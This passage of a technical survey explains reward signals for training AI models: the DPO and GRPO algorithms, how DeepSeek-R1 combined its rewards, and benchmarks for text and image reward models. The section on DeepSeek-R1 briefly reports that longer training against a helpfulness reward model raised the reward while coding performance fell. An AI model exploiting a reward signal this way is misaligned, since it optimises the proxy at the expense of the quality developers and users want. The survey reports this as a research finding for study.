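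Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, involve subject experts in designing rubrics for training agents. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) builds on the gap between generating a good answer and recognising one. Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. Another study in the survey used rubrics to penalise bad steps in mathematical reasoning that an answer check would have missed.

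### DPO: training on pairs without a reward model

All of these rewards can feed into PPO, but PPO is a lot of machinery. *Direct Preference Optimization* showed that when the feedback consists of preference pairs, a developer can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The argument starts from the optimal policy under the usual KL-penalised objective, which is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

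Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy being trained. The second term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Knowing the optimum does not help directly, because nobody can add up Z(x) over all possible texts. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

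r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so the intractable term cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π, and writing y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the other, the reward model's loss turns into a loss on the policy itself:

−log sigmoid( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

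At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins is 50%. Suppose β is 0.1 and an update doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. The difference inside the sigmoid is then 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the prediction rises only to 53%. A prediction of 90% requires the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Small changes per token can achieve this because probabilities multiply over tokens. If both answers have 100 tokens, each token of the preferred answer needs to become only about 12% more probable and each token of the other about 10% less probable.

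Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers the other's, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments, a version without this weighting could make the model produce nonsense.

On Reddit summaries, using a 6-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's in 47% or 54% of the same comparisons, depending on whether its prompt mentioned conciseness, so DPO's four-point lead in the first test is weak evidence. In the dialogue test, the PPO model that the researchers tried did no better than the base model, so they used best-of-128 as a stand-in. The experiments support little more than the claim that DPO is much simpler than PPO and gives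 similar results on models of this size.

DPO is simple, but it generates no new answers during training, so on a fixed dataset the policy never gets feedback on its own later behaviour. Christiano and colleagues and Bai and colleagues had both found fresh comparisons valuable. DPO also needs pairs of answers, so it is poorly suited to a program that marks single answers right or wrong. Researchers have nonetheless adapted it to image generators as Diffusion-DPO.

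### GRPO: scoring each answer against its group

PPO's value network causes problems in reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks. A reasoning model may write a page and then start again to correct a mistake, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer. The value network is also usually about as large as the policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, does away with it. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

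advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the last answer more probable and the other three less probable, especially the first. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a good step in a bad answer also becomes less probable.

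With right-or-wrong rewards, the formula puts the most weight on rare outcomes. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If 15 are correct, each correct answer's advantage is 0.26 and the wrong answer's is −3.9. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

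Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, which is risky when they come from an imperfect reward model. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two groups of four images, one scoring 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and the other 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups get the same advantages, although the differences of 0.001 in the second may be just noise.

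GRPO uses the advantages in a clipped objective like PPO's. It applies the KL penalty in the loss, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token. Guo and colleagues suggest that PPO's version may discourage long answers, because the penalty accumulates as the text grows.

| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | a score for each new answer | scores for a group of new answers | preference pairs |
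| Generates answers during training | yes | yes, several per prompt | no |
| Needs a reward model or a rule | yes | yes | no |
| Needs a value network | yes | no | no |
| Needs a reference model | yes | yes | yes |

GRPO's main benefit over PPO is convenience. Guo and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the usual value of λ, the setting that controls how PPO combines the value network's predictions across tokens. After they tuned λ, PPO came close to GRPO.

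DeepSeek also loosened the limits that earlier systems had placed on how far the policy could change. It replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty limited drift within each 400-step stretch but not over the whole run. In the first reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it set the clipping parameter ε to 10, where InstructGPT had used 0.2. Such a wide range is easier to justify when the reward comes from checking the answer, because a policy that drifts far from its starting point still has to answer correctly to earn a higher reward.

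### How DeepSeek-R1 combined its rewards

DeepSeek designed DeepSeek-R1 to reason as well as R1-Zero while being pleasant to use. It first taught a base model a readable style of reasoning from a few thousand examples, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Next, it trained the base model again on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions from the previous stage, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Both rounds used GRPO.

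The last round mixed several rewards. Rule-based checks still scored answers to maths, code and logic prompts. Another rule rewarded a higher share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered coding performance but made the reasoning easier to read. For general requests, one reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety.

The helpfulness rewards came from AI feedback. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, compared each pair of answers four times, with the order of the two randomised, and the results were averaged. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset, which left 66,000 pairs. They trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

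The table gives results from just before and just after this final round.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 71.2 | 71.5 |

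In DeepSeek's final round, which included preference rewards, AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, while mathematics and science scores hardly changed. The preference rewards probably account for most of the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard gains, since the earlier round, which used only reasoning problems, had raised AlpacaEval by less than 6 points and lowered ArenaHard by almost 4. DeepSeek did not report a final round without preference rewards, so their exact contribution is unknown.

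These gains also do not show directly that people liked the model more, because a version of GPT-4 judged both benchmarks. The reward also resembled the test, since DeepSeek-V3 had compared the training pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the choices of human voters, provides some evidence of what people preferred. A week after its release, DeepSeek-R1 tied for first place there with models from OpenAI and Google, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. But that result reflects the whole training process, not just the last round.

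The final round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400. It had found that with longer training against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. Guo and colleagues concluded that for tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, it was safer to rely on supervised examples and run reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

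That was one laboratory's compromise in January 2025, and we cannot infer from it how developers divide the work in the leading models of late 2026. Preference training remains in use, though. Wang and colleagues, in their April 2026 survey, still treat human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards as the three standard approaches.

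## Which reward models score text, and does a better one train a better language model?

Developers build most text reward models by replacing a language model's last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with a scalar head that outputs a single number. They then train the network with the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting scalar reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score in one pass. This is fast enough to score the hundreds of thousands of answers in a reinforcement learning run, but the score comes with no explanation.

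A generative reward model keeps the ordinary output layer and writes a critique before giving its verdict. It can be an off-the-shelf chat model with a suitable prompt or a model trained for judging. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the judge choose resources for each case, such as an answer key or a program that runs code. Writing critiques and using these resources takes more computation than producing a single score. Off-the-shelf judges also tend to favour style over substance, according to *RightDiff* (2026). Their ratings can be coarse too, as in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where language models rating answers from 1 to 10 often gave several answers to the same prompt the same rating.

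A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, so a good step in a bad answer can still earn a high score. The drawback is that a person or program has to label individual steps. Process reward models have their own benchmarks, and the results below are for models that score or compare whole answers.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) tried to improve reward models by using better data. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, selected 26 million, and used them to train scalar models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

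People checked fewer than 500,000 of the pairs. They could search the web, run code and consult chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. AI judges labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human labels, and looked for new pairs resembling those the model got wrong. These rounds produced about a million pairs.

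The team filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. It kept a pair only if the original label agreed with a reward model trained purely on human-checked data, and also with either the AI judges or the best reward model so far. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels.

Human annotation improved the reward model far more than one would expect from its share of the data. In a test on the first round, filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. A separate test started from a model that averaged 71.0 and varied the information and tools available to human annotators. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. Labels from those who also had written guidance for each pair and could use outside tools raised it to 74.2.

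Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting model, but training on about 290,000 filtered pairs was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The finished 8-billion-parameter model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for that 70-billion-parameter model. It also did better on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more appealing style. Its accuracy there was 86.5%, while the larger model's was 54.0%, which is barely better than guessing.

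Liu and colleagues also combined the judgments of all the AI judges they had used for labelling. The combined judgments averaged 86.0, and one small model nearly matched that with a fraction of the computation. Combining the judges was clearly better for telling correct answers from incorrect ones (89.6 against 83.4), but the small model was slightly better at predicting people's votes on Chatbot Arena (77.3 against 75.7).

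### RewardBench 2

The first RewardBench, released in 2024, became the standard test of reward models. A model must pick the better of two answers, so guessing scores 50%. By 2025 the leading models scored above 90%, but Liu and colleagues found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably come with better scores on other benchmarks.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder and to predict how useful a reward model will be. It has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. In five of its six domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer among four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The table includes the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

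| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise | Skywork score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without invented facts or basic errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | An appropriate response to a potentially harmful request | 96.7 |
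| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question that the user asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally good answers, all better than the wrong ones | 81.2 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

Ties covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Part of a reward model's score depends on whether it rates every right answer above every wrong one, and the rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.5. The order is correct, but the two right answers are 2.0 apart, while "green" and "brown" are only 0.5 apart. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown"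 to "green", so it might learn to answer "red" every time.

Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Some of that drop comes from the format, since picking one answer from four is harder than picking one from two. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led Malik and colleagues' table with 84.1. Precise instruction following was the weakest domain, and 14 of the 21 models in the table scored below 50% on it. The researchers took all four answers to each prompt in this domain from the same language model, so that the answers would be similar in general quality and the test would measure only whether they followed the constraint.

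A generative judge has since scored higher. In *Open Rubric System* (February 2026), a language model compares answers using criteria adapted to each pair. With Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters, the system scored 90.7 overall on RewardBench 2 and 73.5 on its precise instruction following section. But it did worse than the Skywork model on Focus (86.8 against 98.4), and the two scored almost the same on RM-Bench (93.0 against 92.8).

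Other models may have scored above 90.7 since February, and leading AI companies rarely release the reward models they train with, so public scores cannot show which model is the strongest in late 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, an undated page covering 188 test subjects, lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning scores can still rise. Researchers also still use the Skywork model. For example, *PoEM* (September 2026) used it to test a way of predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

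### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

Malik and colleagues first tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained only by imitation, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering maths, code, factual questions and other tasks. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers and selected the highest-scoring one for each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of the answers they selected. The researchers chose a fairly weak generator because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The benchmark therefore probably predicts less about best-of-n with a strong model.

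They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine based on Tülu, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
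| Three weak ones of the same kind | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two based on Tülu, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very bad reward model harmed the policy, but among the nine in the first row, accuracy made almost no difference. The one that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 produced a slightly better policy than the one that scored 68.7. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark and best-of-16 scores, but they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for the models in the first row.

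Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.7, but it falls to about 0.2 without the worst model. The benchmark could therefore be used to spot a terrible reward model, but it was a poor guide to choosing among decent ones.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but count as different lineages because their later training differs. The experiment does not show why lineage matters so much. One possibility is that as PPO changes the policy's answers, a reward model that started from the policy may score the changed answers more reliably. This would matter less in best-of-16, which only chooses among answers the policy already gives. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top reward model to their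 own model instead of using the top model directly.

Liu and colleagues' results give more support to simply choosing an accurate reward model. They trained two policies with four reward models and averaged the results over four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
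| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The more accurate reward model produced the better policy every time. The best reward model for the Qwen policy was based on Llama, so a mismatch between model families is not always harmful. Prompt choice may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Liu and colleagues took their training prompts from the same pool as their preference data, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models did worse when the training prompts differed from those in the preference data. The tests also differed, and the AI judges that grade these chat benchmarks may favour the same kinds of answers as the AI judges that labelled the Skywork data.

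Accuracy gaps within one family of reward models may matter less. *PoEM* found that policies trained with the 3- and 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward models also received high rewards from the 8-billion-parameter one, which scores about 9 points higher on RewardBench 2. The test used a single target model and measured reward, not answer quality.

### One reward model for many users

A reward model that is given only the prompt and the answer produces the same score for every user. If 70% of users prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, the answer it scores higher can match the preference of at most 70% of them. *UXBench Pro* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks do not test whether a reward model captures the preferences of different users.

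*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came from a different user and had a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer at least 4.3 out of 5 on average for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own criteria, the answers written to meet them averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

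Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, choosing the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was right 67% to 72% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These models had no information about the user, so their scores mostly measure how far one person's wishes overlap with what people generally like. The rejected answers were also rated somewhat less helpful in general, which may have made the choice easier.

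When Gemini 3 Flash was given the user's profile and criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. It could apply a user's preferences when they were provided, so inferring them is the harder problem. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues instead trained a separate model to predict the user's criteria from those questions, then gave the predictions to the reward model. This recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the results without any profile.

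These results suggest that a reward model could serve users with different tastes if it had good information about each of them. But they do not directly test disagreement between users, because only one user gave a preference for each pair of answers.

There is also little evidence that a higher score on this benchmark leads to better personalised answers. Ma and colleagues used six scalar reward models to guide a very small language model and compared the reward models' benchmark ranking with the ranking of their results. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Both were higher than for two earlier personalised benchmarks, but with only six models they could easily be due to chance. The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best results with both methods. Two of the six policies trained with PPO ended up worse than the original model, and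 setting the KL penalty to zero may have contributed.

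## Which reward models score images, and how often do they agree with people?

Before anyone trained a reward model on people's choices between images, researchers mostly relied on FID, CLIP similarity and the LAION aesthetic score. These automatic scores all predict people's preferences poorly.

FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-classification network called Inception converts each image into a list of numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are:

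FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + trace( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2) ).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the numbers for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g). A lower FID is better. The formula contains no prompt, so assigning every generated image to the wrong prompt would leave FID unchanged. FID also needs many images at once, so it cannot show which of two images is better.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, asked people to rank images from three generators, each run at three guidance scales, which control how strongly a generator follows the prompt. Across these nine setups, FID's ranking was nearly the reverse of people's (correlation −0.900). The researchers suspect that high guidance produces vivid images, which people usually like but which look less like the ordinary photographs FID compares them with. Because the test varied guidance so much, it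 probably makes FID look worse than it usually is.

Other tests found milder failures of FID. *SDXL* (2023), which introduced a new version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, reports that this version had a worse FID than two earlier ones, although people clearly preferred its images. *Human Preference Score* (2023) found no significant difference in FID between images that users had chosen and those they had passed over. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that FID correctly favoured the preferred images for simple photo captions, but not for more challenging prompts.

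CLIP similarity scores an image against its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, trained so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it is a rough measure of whether the image and prompt match in subject matter. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that images from two generators got higher CLIP scores than real photographs with their own captions, although people judged the photographs the better match.

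The LAION aesthetic score comes from a small predictor added to CLIP and trained on people's ratings of single images. The predictor doesn't use the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong thing can score well.

### ImageReward

Xu and colleagues chose 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and images from Stable Diffusion users. Each prompt had four to nine images. Annotators from a labelling company rated every image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images from best to worst. Inspectors checked each annotation. After two months, the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 compared pairs.

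ImageReward started from BLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on captioned images. BLIP can combine text and image features inside the network, while CLIP processes the text and image separately and compares only the results. The team added a small network that turns the combined features into a score, and trained it on the ranked pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The model overfitted quickly and performed best with 70% of BLIP's transformer layers frozen. The choice of BLIP mattered more than the amount of data. With about 1,000 training prompts, a BLIP-based model reached 63.1% accuracy, slightly higher than that of a CLIP-based model trained on 8,000.

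On 466 test prompts with 6,399 comparisons, ImageReward agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for untrained BLIP, 57.4% for the aesthetic score and 54.8% for CLIP. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

ImageReward predicted annotators' choices 65.1% of the time, about as well as another annotator would. On a separate set of 40 prompts, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs and two researchers on 71.2%.

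A better model could exceed 65.3%, because it could always choose the image that most people prefer. Its highest possible score depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no model could beat about 65%. If they split in the same proportion on every pair, about 78% would side with the majority each time, so an ideal model would score about 78%. The test set may also be easier than the 40 prompts, since Xu and colleagues drew it from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than most.

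The introduction to the ImageReward paper reports a 38.6% lead over CLIP, although the gap in accuracy is only about 10 points. The 38.6% matches a different experiment, in which each scorer selected its top three images from 9, 25 or 64 candidates and annotators ranked the selections. ImageReward's selections won 69.3% of comparisons with CLIP's and lost 30.7%, a difference of 38.6 points. The same subtraction reproduces the paper's leads of 39.6% over the aesthetic score and 31.6% over BLIP. The win rate is good evidence that ImageReward selects better images, but the 38.6% is not a gain in accuracy.

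### PickScore

Xu and colleagues paid annotators to judge images made from other people's prompts, while Kirstain and colleagues built a free web app and recorded which images users preferred for their own prompts. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user could choose again. The resulting dataset, Pick-a-Pic, had 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users when the team ran its experiments.

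The team trained a large version of CLIP on these choices and called the result PickScore. Its score is still the similarity between text and image, multiplied by a learned constant. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry formula, using a target of 50% for ties.

PickScore's accuracy on 500 test examples was 70.5%, against 68.0% for human judges. The scoring rule gave one point for a correct answer and half a point when either the label or the prediction, but not both, was a tie. Under this rule, random guessing and the aesthetic score both scored 56.8%.

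Kirstain and colleagues describe PickScore's performance as superhuman, but acknowledge that the human judges did not know what the user had in mind. The judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues. The team also tuned each model's threshold for declaring a tie but made no such adjustment for the judges. PickScore's lead of 2.5 points on 500 examples could easily be due to chance. The result shows that a model can predict a user's choice about as well as people who don't know the user or what they had in mind.

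PickScore was more clearly useful for ranking generators. The researchers computed Elo ratings from about 14,000 user choices covering 45 combinations of model and guidance scale. The correlation with these ratings was 0.79 for PickScore, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP. PickScore had the advantage of training on choices from the same app.

A few popular prompts make up much of Pick-a-Pic. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of its examples use a prompt that appears more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues had reduced the influence of common prompts by giving their examples less weight in training. The dataset is still in use, and *FestDPO* (2026) describes a second version with 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts.

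Pick-a-Pic also records which user made each choice, so researchers can study differences in taste that a single score averages away. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most comparisons, then tests it on 50 held-out choices per user.

### HPSv2 and HPSv3

ImageReward and PickScore were trained mainly on images made by Stable Diffusion and its variants. Wu, Hao and colleagues wanted a scorer that would also work on images from other generators, so they collected images from nine models along with real photographs. Their dataset, HPDv2, contains 798,090 choices covering 433,760 images.

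The team also had ChatGPT remove style words from the prompts and reduce each one to a plain sentence. About 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mention the website ArtStation. A generator that never saw those words in training would be at a disadvantage.

HPSv2 is a CLIP model trained on image rankings by fifty labellers, who were supervised by seven checkers. None had specialist training in art. The labellers were instructed to consider image quality as well as the match to the prompt, and to put quality first when a well-matched image was badly distorted or blurred. HPSv2 agreed with people on 83.3% of pairs in its own test set. Two people agreed with each other on 78.1%, and one person agreed with the group average on 85.0%.

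*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) updated both the data and the model. The team added images from newer generators, about 58,000 high-quality photographs, and images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, along with the choices its users had made. The new dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons. Apart from the Midjourney data, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and the team trained only on pairs where its confidence in the judges' shared choice exceeded 95%. This filter gives cleaner labels but removes many close decisions.

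HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. It predicts a mean and a spread for each score instead of a single number. The probability that image 1 beats image 2 becomes

P = average of sigmoid( r₁ − r₂ ), with r₁ drawn from N(μ₁, σ₁) and r₂ from N(μ₂, σ₂).

If the mean scores differ by 2 and neither score has any spread, P is 88%. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, P falls to about 73%. The model can therefore represent uncertainty about a pair without giving both images the same mean score.

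The larger backbone improved accuracy much more than the new loss did. On the HPDv3 test set, accuracy was 63.5% with CLIP, 66.3% with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and 76.3% with the 7-billion-parameter version. Adding the new loss, which predicts the spread, raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy to 76.9%. Switching to a vision-language model did not always improve accuracy, since the smaller Qwen2-VL scored 57.9% on ImageReward's test set, against 62.4% for CLIP.

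### Comparing the scores

Ma, Shui and colleagues compared these models on four test sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last row shows human agreement from the earlier studies.

| Scorer | Backbone | Preference data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP | none | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| Aesthetic score | CLIP | ratings of single images | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
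| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 pairs, paid annotators | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 choices, app users | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices, paid annotators | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million choices, paid annotators and Midjourney users | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| One person | – | – | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 | – |

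Scores can't be compared across columns. Random guessing scores 56.8% under the rule used in the Pick-a-Pic column, so ImageReward's 61.1% is only a little better than chance. The human figure in that column measures how well outsiders guess a user's choice, while the human figures in the ImageReward and HPDv2 columns measure agreement between annotators.

The two test sets also differ in how hard their images are to rank. In HPDv2, labellers agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The lower figure is close to the agreement between ImageReward's annotators, whose images all came from Stable Diffusion. HPSv2's drop from 83.3% on HPDv2 to 65.7% on ImageReward's test set therefore probably reflects harder comparisons more than a failure to generalise. The aesthetic score,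 which ignores the prompt, drops even more, from 76.8% to 57.4%. It apparently does well when one generator makes much better-looking images than another.

On each test set, the models trained on similar data usually do best. PickScore beats HPSv2 by almost 7 points on Pick-a-Pic but loses to it by 3.5 on HPDv2. HPSv3 leads on three of the four sets. Its results on Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 are more persuasive than its large lead on HPDv3, which resembles its training data. On ImageReward's test set, the best result was 67.5%, from MPS, another CLIP-based model. This is only 2.4 points above the original ImageReward, so progress on close comparisons has been slow.

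### Judges built on vision-language models

HPSv3 uses a vision-language model to score images directly, but such models can also answer questions about images in words. UnifiedReward, from *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025), is a 7-billion-parameter model that evaluates images, videos and written answers about them. It is built on LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model. Each evaluation takes about one second, or three seconds with a short explanation. Its developers tested its image judgments on a different benchmark, GenAI-Bench, so it is not in the table above.

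UnifiedReward-Think, the successor to UnifiedReward, reasons through several aspects of the images before judging them. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that learning to reason this way also improved the model's judgments when it gave them without written reasoning. A developer could therefore train the model to reason but skip the reasoning when scoring images.

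The reward model in *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) takes a prompt, two images and a list of criteria, and answers whether the second image is better than the first. The reward is the probability it assigns to the word "yes". During generator training, the second image is the new one and the first is a strong earlier image for the same prompt.

The ByteDance team built versions with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each to train two image generators with ReFL. It measured accuracy on 2,500 in-house pairs and on more than 4,000 pairs from the public ImageReward and HPS datasets. The last two columns give people's ratings, on a 100-point scale, of how well the trained generators' images matched their prompts.

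| Reward model size | In-house accuracy | Public accuracy | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

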